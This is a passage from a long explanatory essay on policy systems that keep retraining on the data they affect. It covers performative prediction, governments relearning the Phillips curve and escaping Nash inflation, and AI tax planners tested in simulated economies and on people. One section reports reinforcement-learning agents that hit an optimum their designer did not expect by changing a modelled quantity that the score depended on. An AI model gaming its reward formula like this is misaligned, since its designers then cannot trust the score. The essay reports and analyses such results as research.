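For example, let *b* = −0.5 and let *s* alternate between 2 and 2.5 from month to month. From any starting charge, the system converges to a stable cycle in which it charges $2 in the months when *s* is 2 and $1 in the months when *s* is 2.5. Because each charge is based on the previous month's readings, the charge is always high when it should be low. A rule that took into account which month it was would avoid this.

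Slow drift is easier to follow. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that depend partly on people's response to the model and partly on outside changes. If a share α of the data is beyond the model's influence, the contraction factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. So if half of the readings in the *b* = −1.2 city came from traffic that doesn't respond to the charge, the factor would be 0.6 and full steps would converge. But outside changes can also move the stable point, and the paper's bound on the accumulated loss grows with the total distance that point moves.

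In the road-charge example, suppose *b* = 0.5 and the fixed point rises by 10 cents a month. Each month the system halves the gap between the charge and the fixed point, and then the fixed point rises again, so the charge ends up trailing by 20 cents. This tracking error stays constant while the drift continues. With *b* = 0.95, the charge would end up trailing by $2.

Changing conditions also make the method for finding *b* unreliable. If *s* moved between the two revisions, the ratio of the changes reflects both drift and feedback, and the city can't separate them without further assumptions.

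### Which assumptions a society would break

A city with a single charge could plausibly meet these theorems' conditions, at least for a while, but a whole society would violate several of them at once.

The basic theory assumes no memory, meaning that a policy produces the same data regardless of what came before it. But firms that moved away because of a high charge don't all come back in the month it falls. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) gives an example in which the outcome depends with equal strength ε on the previous outcome and on the current model. Retraining sets the model equal to the previous outcome, so the two effects add up and the process converges only if ε is below ½, whereas the memoryless condition would allow any ε below 1.

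Brown and colleagues also study a method in which the operator keeps one model in place until people have finished adjusting, and only then retrains. This requires less retraining, but it doesn't make their example converge at ε = 0.6, because the full response to a model is then 1.5 times the change in the model. Slow responses can sometimes help, though. If half the drivers in the *b* = −1.2 city respond one month late, the charge converges even with full steps, because the delay spreads out their reaction. So it's hard to say in general whether memory makes a society more or less stable under this kind of policy.

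Societies also have thresholds. A family either sells its car or keeps it, and a student just below a cutoff gets help that a student just above it doesn't. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood of graduation jumps at the predicted risk that triggers extra support. When outcomes jump like this, a stable point may not exist. In the standard example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher, so a forecast retrained on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

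Farina and Perdomo get around this by allowing randomisation. They prove that if the operator picks at random among the successive models of a "no-regret" learning method, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. A method has no regret if its average loss ends up nearly as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. In the 0, 1, 0, 1 example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest is a no-regret method, and its forecasts approach the optimum of ½.

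Not every cycle qualifies. The city that alternates between a $0 and a $2 toll has an average index of −1.4, while a steady $0.80 toll would have scored 0.32 on the same measured benefits. Even where the theorem applies, the government would have to choose policies by lottery. That might be tolerable for a toll, but it's hard to imagine a country choosing its pension rules this way each month. The theorem also guarantees only stability, so a stable mixture can still be worse than some policy that would have produced different data.

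These results also assume a single decision-maker. In practice, neighbouring towns set their own charges, navigation apps redirect drivers and the national government changes the fuel tax. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove that several decision-makers who predict the same outcome can reach a stable and optimal result under some conditions, but that updating too aggressively can lead to instability and even chaos in the mathematical sense. This can happen to decision-makers who might each have been stable alone.

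The data may be incomplete too. If the city has sensors only on the main roads, the system has no data on the traffic that its charge pushes into side streets. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on the outcomes the operator observes can undermine the guarantee of convergence. It proposes planning for the worst case within a known range of uncertainty, which keeps the result within a bounded distance of the true stable point. To use this method, the city needs at least a rough idea of what it isn't measuring.

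Finally, every theorem here keeps the loss function fixed, so none covers a change in what people value. Such a change might show up in the data as a change in *s* or *b* if the index includes reported wellbeing, but it might not show up at all if the index includes only travel times and air quality.

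## When a government keeps relearning how its public responds

A government can fit the wrong model to its public and still find its forecasts confirmed year after year. Macroeconomists have studied one such case in detail, in which a government re-estimates the link between inflation and unemployment every period, resets its policy to match, and ends up with inflation that benefits nobody. Depending on how the government learns, it either stays there or repeatedly finds a better policy by chance and then loses it.

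Governments often use statistical relations in past data to choose policies. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that such a relation may hold only because of how people behaved under the old policy, so it can change as soon as the government acts on it. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. A government might conclude that it can reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But suppose inflation lowers unemployment only when it is unexpected, because firms mistake the rise in their own prices for strong demand and hire more workers. Once everyone expects the higher inflation, the extra hiring stops but the inflation remains.

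Policymakers can still learn from data, but they need relations that hold when policy changes, such as the one between unemployment and *surprise* inflation. It is less clear whether a government that simply keeps updating its estimates will ever find such a relation.

### The model

Thomas Sargent set out the model in his 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*, and Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, worked out its mathematics. In the simplest version, with their numbers, it has five parts:

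- Unemployment is 5%, minus the amount by which inflation exceeds what the public expected, plus a random shock. The 5% is the natural rate, the average when inflation surprises nobody.
- The government picks a target for inflation and hits it apart from a random control error. Both kinds of shock have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.
- The public knows how the government chooses, so it expects exactly the target.
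- The government doesn't know any of this. It believes that unemployment equals *a* + *b* × inflation plus noise, with no role for expectations.
- The government wants the sum of unemployment squared and inflation squared to be as small as possible.

Each period the government estimates *a* and *b* from past data by regression, which means fitting the straight line that comes closest to the data points. It then picks the target *x* that minimises (*a* + *bx*)² + *x*², which is

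*x* = −*ab*/(1 + *b*²).

The economy produces a new pair of inflation and unemployment figures, and the government starts again. It treats its latest estimates as certain and permanent, although it will revise them next period. (Economists call this anticipated utility.)

Nothing in this economy drifts, so only the government's beliefs can change its policy. The public always expects the target, so unemployment averages 5% whatever the target is, and the best target under the government's own loss function is therefore zero.

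### When a binding rule beats choosing afresh

Suppose the government knows the true model but picks its target each period after the public has formed its expectations. If the public expects inflation of *e*, the government's best reply is *x* = (5 + *e*)/2. The table leaves out the random shocks.

| Expected inflation (%) | Government's best reply (%) | Unemployment (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
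| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 |
| 3.75 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 38.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

If the public expects zero inflation, keeping the promise gives a loss of 25 and breaking it gives 12.5, so the government breaks it. A public that understands this won't expect zero. The only expectation the government will fulfil is 5%, which gives a loss of 50. Economists call this the Nash inflation rate, because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If the government cut inflation to zero while the public still expected 5%, unemployment would jump to 10% and the loss to 100.

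Now suppose the government can bind itself to an inflation target before the public forms its expectations. Expected inflation then equals the target, and unemployment is 5% whatever the target is. The best target is therefore zero, which gives a loss of 25. Zero inflation is the Ramsey, or commitment, rate in this example.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. Economists call it time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is no longer the best one to carry out once people have relied on it. A binding rule halves the loss here, even though the government that chooses afresh knows the true model and calculates correctly. Sargent and Williams, in *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, attribute the problem to the timing of the decisions rather than to a wrong model or a bad objective. A policy optimiser designed to reconsider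 its policy every month has the same timing.

A different objective would also remove the temptation. If the government aimed for 5% unemployment instead of zero, its best reply would be *e*/2, and zero would be the only inflation rate the public could correctly expect. But whoever wrote that objective would need to know the natural rate. This model also leaves out a drawback of binding rules, which is that they can't respond to circumstances nobody foresaw.

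### Beliefs that the data never contradict

Suppose the government that doesn't know the true model believes that *a* = 10 and *b* = −1. The formula gives an inflation target of 5%. With the target fixed, only control errors move inflation. An error that pushes inflation up to 5.3% surprises the public and lowers unemployment to 4.7% on average, so a regression on these data gives a slope of −1. Average inflation and average unemployment are both 5%, so the intercept is 10, and both estimates match what the government already believed.

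This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a set of beliefs that the data produced by acting on them never contradict. The beliefs are right about everything that happens in the equilibrium but can be wrong about what would happen under another policy. Here the government believes that zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment, when it would really mean 5%. It never tries zero, so it never finds out. (In the terms of performative prediction, its policy is stable but far from optimal.)

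Self-confirming equilibrium is therefore a precise example of settling on a mistake. The government could halve its loss at any time, by its own measure, but its records contain no evidence of this. Another thousand periods of data would only make it more confident. Its forecasts are as accurate as anyone's could be, so auditing its forecast errors would not reveal the mistake.

Inflation is 5%, as before, but the remedy is different. The power to make binding promises would let a government that knows the true model avoid this inflation, but a government with these mistaken beliefs would use it to commit to 5%.

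The government needs to run an experiment, but Cho and colleagues point out that it can detect its mistake only if the inflation rate that the public *expects* varies enough. Unannounced random changes to inflation would not help, because they surprise people. Surprises really do move unemployment, so the regression would again give a slope of −1.

Suppose the government announced a different target each period, averaging 5% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Unemployment would not respond to the announced part, so the slope would be −0.3²/(0.3² + 0.9²), or −0.1, and the intercept would be 5.5. The formula would give a target of about 0.5%. The experiment would work even though the government's model still left out expectations.

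But this government sees no reason to run the experiment. By its own estimates, a period at 3% inflation would mean 7% unemployment and raise the loss from 50 to 58. Since it treats its estimates as certain, it also expects to learn nothing from the experiment. Cho and colleagues call this an experimentation trap, because only a government that already suspected the truth would want to generate the data that reveal it.

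### How long to remember old data

Whether the government stays in the trap depends on its gain, the weight it gives to the newest observation.

With a decreasing gain, the newest observation has a weight of 1/*t* in period *t*. Every observation counts equally, so after a thousand periods a new one hardly matters. With a constant gain, the newest observation always has the same weight, and older ones lose influence over time. At a gain of 0.025, an observation loses half its influence in about 27 periods. A constant gain is a sensible precaution if the government suspects that the economy is changing.

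QuantEcon's online lecture *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* simulates both kinds of government for 1,000 periods. Their regression also includes unemployment and inflation from the previous two periods. With a decreasing gain, inflation stays close to 5% throughout. With a constant gain of 0.025, inflation drops almost to zero, stays low for a long time, climbs slowly back and then drops again. It averages 1.41% and is below 2% in 77% of periods.

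The comparison is imperfect because the decreasing-gain government starts out as confident as if it had seen 5,000 periods of data, while the constant-gain government starts with the equivalent of 300. QuantEcon notes that lower initial confidence makes even the decreasing-gain government prone to leaving 5%. The two still differ in the long run, because the forces that drive beliefs away from the equilibrium die out over time with a decreasing gain but persist with a constant gain.

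This result is slightly odd, because the usual statistical advice for an economy that never changes would be to weight all the data equally, since discounting old data only makes the estimates noisier. Here the noise helps because it sometimes moves the target, which creates an experiment that the government would never have chosen to run.

### How beliefs escape and return

Two forces act on the government's beliefs. The mean dynamics are the average direction in which new data push them, and they eventually lead to the self-confirming equilibrium. The escape dynamics come from unusual runs of shocks that push beliefs away from that equilibrium. Both follow predictable paths. Although escapes begin by chance, Cho and colleagues prove that almost all of them take nearly the same route when the gain is small.

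An escape is most likely to start with a run of small coincidences. For example, inflation comes in 0.3 points above target, which should lower unemployment by 0.3 points, but an unrelated shock raises unemployment by the same amount. Next period, inflation comes in below target and the unrelated shock lowers unemployment, so the effects cancel again. Unemployment stays at 5% while inflation moves, so inflation seems to have no effect on it. The estimated slope becomes flatter, and the government lowers its inflation target because it sees less to gain from inflation.

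The public expects the lower target, so unemployment still averages 5%. The government now has data from two inflation rates with the same unemployment, which flattens the slope further and leads to another cut. By this stage it no longer needs luck. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation* computes points along such a route, and the formula for *x* gives the target at each of them:

| Estimated slope *b* | Estimated intercept *a* | Inflation target (%) |
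|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| −0.65 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| −0.23 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| −0.07 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| −0.02 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

The opposite run of coincidences is just as likely at the start. It makes the slope look steeper, so the government raises its target. But a higher target also has no effect on average unemployment, so the new data make the slope look flatter and the government lowers its target again. Changing the target in either direction always produces evidence of a flatter slope, which speeds up an escape to low inflation and slows one to high inflation.

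This asymmetry depends on the regression's running record of how much inflation usually varies, which lags behind events. Inflation hardly varied during the long spell at 5%, so the first unusual readings had a very large influence. When QuantEcon repeated the calculation with a record that updated instantly, the route to *higher* inflation became the faster one. Chance errors therefore do not necessarily push a learning system towards better policies.

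The better policy does not last either. A slope near zero correctly describes the effect of announced changes in inflation, but not of surprises. Once the target settles near zero, control errors again cause most of the movement in inflation and produce data with a slope of −1. As older data lose weight in its estimates, the government rediscovers the trade-off and tries to exploit it, and inflation drifts back towards 5%.

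### How often escapes happen

QuantEcon simulated hundreds of governments that all started at the self-confirming equilibrium with the simple regression. It counted a government as having escaped once its beliefs had moved nearly all the way to those that support zero inflation.

| Gain | Average number of periods before the first escape |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 28 |
| 0.02 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 174 |
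| 0.005 | 406 |
| 0.001 | 4,629 |

If a period is a month, the first escape comes after about six and a half years on average at a gain of 0.02. At gains from 0.005 to 0.1, every simulated government escaped towards low inflation, and its target was below 1% when it did.

Cho and colleagues describe escapes as rare because their theorems concern the limit as the gain approaches zero, where the average wait for an escape grows exponentially. QuantEcon shows that this description is misleading at ordinary gains. In a run of 20,000 periods with a gain of 0.02, the target averaged 2.47%. It was above 4% only 10% of the time and below 2% for 34% of the time. A government like this spends little time at the equilibrium its beliefs tend towards.

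Escapes come sooner when the government's regression also includes unemployment and inflation from the previous two periods. Defining an escape as average inflation over 20 periods falling below 1%, QuantEcon finds a median wait of 102 periods at a gain of 0.005, compared with 286 for the simple regression. The extra variables add nothing at the equilibrium, where both governments choose 5% inflation. But they allow the government to conclude that inflation lowers unemployment only briefly, which is easier to discover by accident than that there is no trade-off at all. If the government is patient enough to care about the long run, it then cuts inflation close to zero.

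Escapes also happen outside central banking, but not in every setting. *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models* (Williams, 2018) studies a monopolist that keeps re-estimating the demand for its product. Its price repeatedly jumps and then falls back if its cost and demand shocks are correlated, but these large swings disappear if the shocks are independent. Williams notes that in many models a large departure from equilibrium would be only a rare aberration. An operator therefore can't count on chance to free a policy optimiser from a self-confirming mistake.

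### Learning that goes in cycles

Using a constant gain amounts to assuming that *a* and *b* drift over time in a particular way. Sargent and Williams let the government make other assumptions. It still believes that the coefficients follow a random walk, each changing by a random step every period, but it can hold any belief, called its prior, about how large those steps are and how they are correlated.

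Some priors make the self-confirming equilibrium unstable. Sargent and Williams start from the prior that matches a constant gain, then make the government more confident that the slope is steady by cutting the variance it assumes for the slope's steps. At 70% of the original variance, the government's beliefs circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it, and inflation swings regularly between roughly the Nash and Ramsey rates. The economy has no cycles of its own, so these come from the government's learning. They don't need unusual shocks, and they persist however small the gain is.

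Other priors leave the equilibrium stable but change how long the government stays near it. At a gain of 0.03, the average wait for an escape is 39 periods under the original prior. It is 10 periods if the government thinks changes in the slope and the intercept are less closely correlated, and 803 if it is more confident that the intercept is steady. With the less correlated prior, halving the gain to 0.015 lengthens the average wait to 937 periods. Few governments could say confidently which of these priors they hold, so predicting a real government's behaviour from this model seems close to hopeless.

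Sargent and Williams also explain why earlier simulations by the economist Christopher Sims behaved differently, with inflation falling from its Nash rate and apparently staying low for good. When they reproduced one of his cases, with a Nash rate of 6%, inflation averaged 0.61% over 10,000 periods. The government assumed that random shocks to unemployment were a fifth of their true size, so it read too much of the noise as real changes in the coefficients and kept revising its beliefs. When Sargent and Williams corrected this assumption, inflation went to 6%. The government then had a more accurate view of the noise but a worse policy, because it still made the deeper mistake of leaving out expectations.

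### Was the American disinflation an escape?

American inflation rose through the late 1960s and the 1970s, then fell sharply in the early 1980s while Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve. Sargent's book compares two explanations. In one, policymakers came to accept the theory that inflation can't lower unemployment permanently. In the other, they kept refitting their Phillips curves until the estimates led them to stop inflating, much as in an escape.

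Some evidence favours the second explanation. The simulated paths have roughly the right shape, with a sudden fall that does not require a large shock. According to QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles*, Sargent and colleagues fitted a version of the model to post-war American data in 2006 and found a sequence of government beliefs that would explain both the rise and the fall.

The economist Giorgio Primiceri and Sims both objected that the beliefs behind that result were implausible, as did Sargent himself in 2008. The model fitted the data only if the government believed that the coefficients drifted a great deal, which made its view of the economy change sharply from month to month. The government's unemployment forecasts were also poor.

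Carboni and Ellison replied in 2009 by requiring the model to reproduce the Federal Reserve's own unemployment forecasts. QuantEcon reports that this shrank the estimated drift by orders of magnitude and removed the wild swings, while the model still explained the broad rise and fall of inflation. I think this answers the complaint about implausible beliefs well. But steadily evolving beliefs are much stronger evidence that the Federal Reserve learned from its data than that a lucky run of shocks let it escape high inflation.

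The timing also fits poorly. QuantEcon describes an extension by Ellison and Yates in which escapes are more likely when there are few shocks that policy can offset. The calm mid-1980s look like such a period, but core inflation had already fallen in 1980–82, when shocks were unusually large.

A more basic difficulty is that inflation falls in the model without raising unemployment. The public expects each cut in the target, so unemployment stays around 5% throughout an escape. In reality, American unemployment rose to nearly 11% in late 1982, which suggests that the fall in inflation took many people by surprise. A government that refitted the simple Phillips curve to those years would have estimated a strong trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and concluded that it should let inflation rise again. The simple version of the model therefore can't explain why the Federal Reserve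 persisted.

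## What AI planners have done in simulated economies

The government in the inflation model learns from its data, but its public follows a fixed formula. Since 2020, researchers have built simulated economies in which the taxpayers learn too. The government and the taxpayers both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards.

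An influential early example is the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce and Harvard first described in 2020. Its planner is a small policy optimiser that resets income taxes every simulated year.

### A small economy with a tax planner

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a world of 25 by 25 squares where four workers collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in increments of 5%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner has data on prices and what each worker owns, but not on skills.

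Each worker tries to maximise (*C*^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − *L*, where *C* is the worker's coins and *L* is the labour done so far. The first 100 coins are worth about 44 on this scale and the next 100 about 32, while building a house always adds 2.1 to *L*. So a rich worker has less reason than a poor one to build another house.

The researchers gave the planner one of two objectives. The first is a weighted sum of the workers' scores, with more weight on those with lower incomes. The second is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For four workers, the second objective multiplies out to

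2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × third poorest + 0 × richest,

where each term is that worker's coins. An extra coin for the richest worker therefore adds nothing, and nobody's labour counts at all. Plenty of people who care about both equality and productivity would reject that formula if they saw it written out.

### Why the training is unstable

When the planner and workers learn at the same time, each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Suppose a worker learns that building houses is profitable at a 20% tax. The planner then tries an 80% tax, building is no longer profitable, and the worker learns to do nothing. The planner now observes that nobody builds, so it has no evidence that a lower tax would help.

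Zheng and colleagues deal with this by training in stages. The workers first learn in a world without taxes, where the penalty for labour starts small and grows. Without this stage, an untrained worker acting at random would incur a large penalty for labour, earn almost nothing and might settle on idleness. The researchers then introduce taxes, with a maximum rate of 10% that they gradually raise.

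At first the planner sets these taxes almost at random, so that the workers learn to respond to many rates before the planner starts to optimise. The researchers control this through entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the training objective. Entropy measures how random a choice is, and it is about 3.0 if the planner picks evenly among 21 rates and 0 if it always picks the same one. As the researchers reduce the planner's bonus, the planner can begin to settle on a tax schedule. The planner and the workers then learn together for most of a billion steps.

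Training converges partly because of these choices. This economy could also settle into mass idleness, and the researchers designed the training to avoid that. A real government can't make work easier while its citizens learn how to earn a living, or set random taxes for a few thousand years of practice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these methods can converge to poor policies without any sign that something is wrong, and that small implementation details can determine whether they converge at all. A planner that settles in training is therefore weak evidence that a real government and its public would settle.

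### How well the taxes worked

The main comparison is with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate at each income level to

(1 − *G*)/(1 − *G* + *ae*),

where *G* is the weight that society puts on people above that income, *a* describes the shape of the income distribution and *e* is the elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. With *G* = 0.4 and *a* = 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

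In the simulated four-worker economy, a standard regression estimates the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula produced the highest welfare with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this difference to trade, which the formula ignores. When the planner taxes the top earner more, that worker buys less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who sell them lose income.

The AI planner did better than the formula even when the formula used its best elasticity. With four workers, the planner scored over 8% higher on weighted utility and over 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. In a simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner and the formula chose nearly the same taxes, which is evidence that the method works.

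The planner set its highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on the bracket above. The workers learned to exploit this by alternating between high and low incomes. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years has 222 coins taxed at the highest rates, but one who earns 300 in one year and nothing in the next has only 121. The planner still outperformed the alternatives despite this avoidance.

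The first version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) reported that an AI planner's taxes achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity in simulation than the Saez formula. The advantage was less clear with real people. When paid online participants played a game under an AI tax policy that had not been recalibrated, the trade-off was similar to the formula's, although welfare weighted towards low earners was higher.

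*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tested a later planner in the same four-worker world. This planner achieved more equality than a standard reinforcement-learning planner, with about the same productivity. The workers kept learning as the planner set taxes, but its objective was again fixed as equality times productivity.

### Planners built on language models

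*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Llama 3.1, to play both the planner and up to 100 workers. Each worker has a fixed skill and a written persona, such as an entrepreneur who dislikes taxes. The planner maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income. Each new prompt lists earlier tax schedules and the welfare they produced, and the researchers don't retrain the model.

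How well the planner did depended heavily on the length of the tax year:

| Steps in a tax year | Approximate number of tax years | Welfare as % of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39 | 62.3 |
| 16 | 38 | 64.9 |
| 64 | 31 | 84.9 |
| 128 | 47 | 90.0 |
| 256 | 23 | 90.0 |

Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new taxes. If a planner revises taxes sooner, it evaluates each schedule using behaviour that still partly reflects the previous one. Extra revisions didn't make up for this, as 39 short tax years gave much worse results than 23 long ones. If real taxpayers took three years to adjust, a planner that revised taxes annually would have the same problem.

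The planner also settles partly because of its prompt, which instructs it to explore different rates and then choose the schedule with the highest welfare. In one setting, the planner reached 84.9% of the best possible welfare with the full prompt, 77.9% without the instruction to explore, and 63.0% without the instruction to choose the best schedule.

In the seven-bracket experiment, the planner raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%, despite the abstract's claim that the planner improves on Saez taxes. The comparison somewhat favours the Saez-style schedule, because the search for it started from the planner's solution.

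Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect a new planner every year. With 100 workers, the winner changed almost annually, and each new planner reset the tax schedule. Welfare jumped when the new schedule was good and drifted when it was poor. With three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Karten and colleagues argue that elections stabilise long-run outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the 100-worker run. They did not change the workers' skills during a run, and they warn that doing so might reveal further instability.

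### Planning for more than one goal

Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist escapes the Lucas critique because its simulated public responds to every new policy. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to a general two-layer framework, in which a leader sets the rules, followers respond, and the two sides take turns to update. In its tax example, the leader is a government that maximises the sum of households' rewards. Households worked less, consumed more and scored much higher than without taxes. But a system with no taxes is an easy baseline to beat, and Evans and colleagues do not try to prove that the two sides will converge.

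The framework addresses only part of the critique. Simulated households change their behaviour when taxes change, but they always maximise the logarithm of consumption minus a cost for work. If real households have different goals, or their goals change, the model will predict the wrong response.

Evans, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE* (a shorter paper with the same title), come closer to testing a change of objective. They simulate a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, whose objective can be profit, market share or a mixture of the two. During training they vary the weight on profit between 0 and 1 and give the program the current weight as an input. The trained program matches results that previously required separate training for each weight. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues trained a new planner for each objective.

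A city could train its road-charge system in the same way, and the council could then change the weight on clean air without retraining. But this would work only for concerns already in the index.

### Mechanisms tested on people

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained to share a common pool among four players. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner gives units to the players, who decide how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%. If the planner hands out all 200, the players can keep about 57 between them without shrinking the pool, because the other 143 grow back to 200. The planner's objective is to maximise the total that players keep over the whole game.

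*Deep mechanism design* notes that such games often have several equilibria, including one where everyone cooperates and one where everyone takes too much. A planner might help a group reach the cooperative one.

Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game, and then trained the planner on these imitations. They tested it on new participants against three simpler rules, with 40 groups for each:

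| How the pool is shared | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Players still active at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | All four |
| Half equally, half in proportion to returns | 30% | All four |
| In proportion to each player's last return | 60% | Never all four |
| By the learned planner | 65% | All four in 55% of these games |

Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and can never rejoin. The learned planner also cut such players off, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. In total, its players kept about 150% more than players under the best of the simpler rules.

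The researchers later retrained the planner once, with data from 453 more groups. When new groups played three games in a row with this version, they kept more in the third game than in the first, whereas under the proportional rule they kept less. The players were therefore still adapting, and three games are too few to show how their behaviour would have settled.

Koster and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that imitates the learned planner. It shares a fraction (*R*/200)^22 of the pool equally, where *R* is the number of units in the pool, and divides the rest in proportion to what each player returned. A full pool of 200 units is shared equally, but at 180 units only about 10% is. The retrained planner produced higher total earnings than this rule, but the rule gave more equal results. Players also called the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with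 it again.

If those answers reflect what the players value, an operator who kept the learned planner for its higher score would be choosing stagnation. But some of the preference may have come from the instructions, because players with the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while those with the learned planner were told only its goal.

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes another planner, which recommended connections for players in a cooperation game to make or break. Groups finished with a cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections were fixed. This planner was also lenient with uncooperative players and tried to draw them back into cooperating. Both experiments suggest that methods developed on simulated people can work on real ones, at least in short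 games with simple rules.

### An optimum that the designer did not expect

In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) proposes a score for how automation affects a country. The score is the product of three components, which he calls agency, wellbeing and economic stability. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, so its numbers are not a guide to real economies, but it is an interesting case of a simulation producing results its designer did not expect.

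For a scenario that resembles the United States, Kandasamy's formula puts the best level of automation at zero hours a week, with a score of about 0.9. He then had three programs, representing government, industry and the population, learn by trial and error with the score as their reward. They automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour week and reached scores of 1.4 to 1.7. Automation was still rising during training, so it may not have reached a stable level.

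Kandasamy argues that the programs gave up adequate wages in exchange for free time. The agency component fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, from which he concludes that wages had dropped below a living wage. But agency in his formula also falls for other reasons. If automation frees 35 hours, employment is 95%, and 55% of the freed time goes to family and rest (the most the simulation allows), agency is 0.68 and wellbeing is about 2.3 even if wages stay above the floor. Both figures are within the ranges he reports, so the scores alone don't show that wages fell below a living wage.

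The result was probably a surprise because the designer's optimum assumed a fixed share of freed time for family and rest, which the programs could change. The formula set that share at only 10%. At 10%, wellbeing could not exceed about 1.3, yet it reached 2.0 to 2.4 in the simulation, so the programs must have raised the share considerably.

### What the simulations hold fixed

In most of these experiments the objective stays the same, and even the market maker only switches between goals that its designers chose in advance. The simulated workers also value coins or consumption and dislike labour by the same formula throughout a run. Real participants could change their minds, but the experiments by Koster and colleagues lasted only about 15 to 35 minutes.

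These experiments can therefore reveal only a narrow kind of stagnation, in which a planner fails to find a better option among those it has. A planner that found the best tax schedule could keep it forever without stagnating, because nothing in its world would ever make another schedule better. The options are also limited, since the AI Economist can only adjust tax rates. (Some other models do let an AI system change people's values.)

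Researchers could test for the broader kind by changing the workers' tastes halfway through a run without changing the planner's objective. If the workers came to value free time much more, researchers could measure how far welfare fell by the workers' new standards and whether the planner restored it.

### What governments use

Rawat's 2026 survey describes real uses of reinforcement learning in recommendations, online marketplaces, business operations, physical systems and the training of AI models. It lists no government that lets such a system set taxes, benefits or other public policy by itself. One could still exist, since a survey of one technique could miss a ministry's own software, and a policy optimiser doesn't have to use reinforcement learning.

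The closest commercial systems to these AI planners set prices and manage bids. In government, Singapore's road tolls are a close match, although the transport authority still decides when to change them. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy. Koster and colleagues expect machine learning to inform human policymakers without replacing them.

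## Whether step-by-step improvement can go in circles

The planners in the simulated economies scored every tax schedule by one fixed formula. Real voters disagree, and their tastes change as they get used to a policy. Either fact can lead a system back to policies it has already replaced, even if most or all people prefer each new policy to the last.

### One fixed ranking

A system can't go in circles if it uses one transitive ranking of its policies and changes policy only when the new one ranks strictly higher. Transitive means that if *x* ranks above *y* and *y* above *z*, then *x* ranks above *z*. If the system returned to a policy it had left, that policy would have to rank above itself, which is impossible. If the list of policies is finite, the system therefore stops eventually. With ten policies, it makes at most nine changes.

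The city that alternated between a $0 and a $2 road charge is not a counterexample, because it measured the benefit of the charge again each month, so its ranking of the charges kept changing.

A weighted sum of people's satisfaction gives a ranking of this kind, but some other ways of combining people's preferences don't.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose a city has three equally large groups and three possible road charges: low, high, and one that varies by the hour.

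| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Low | Hourly | High |
| Roadside residents | Hourly | High | Low |
| Bus riders | High | Low | Hourly |

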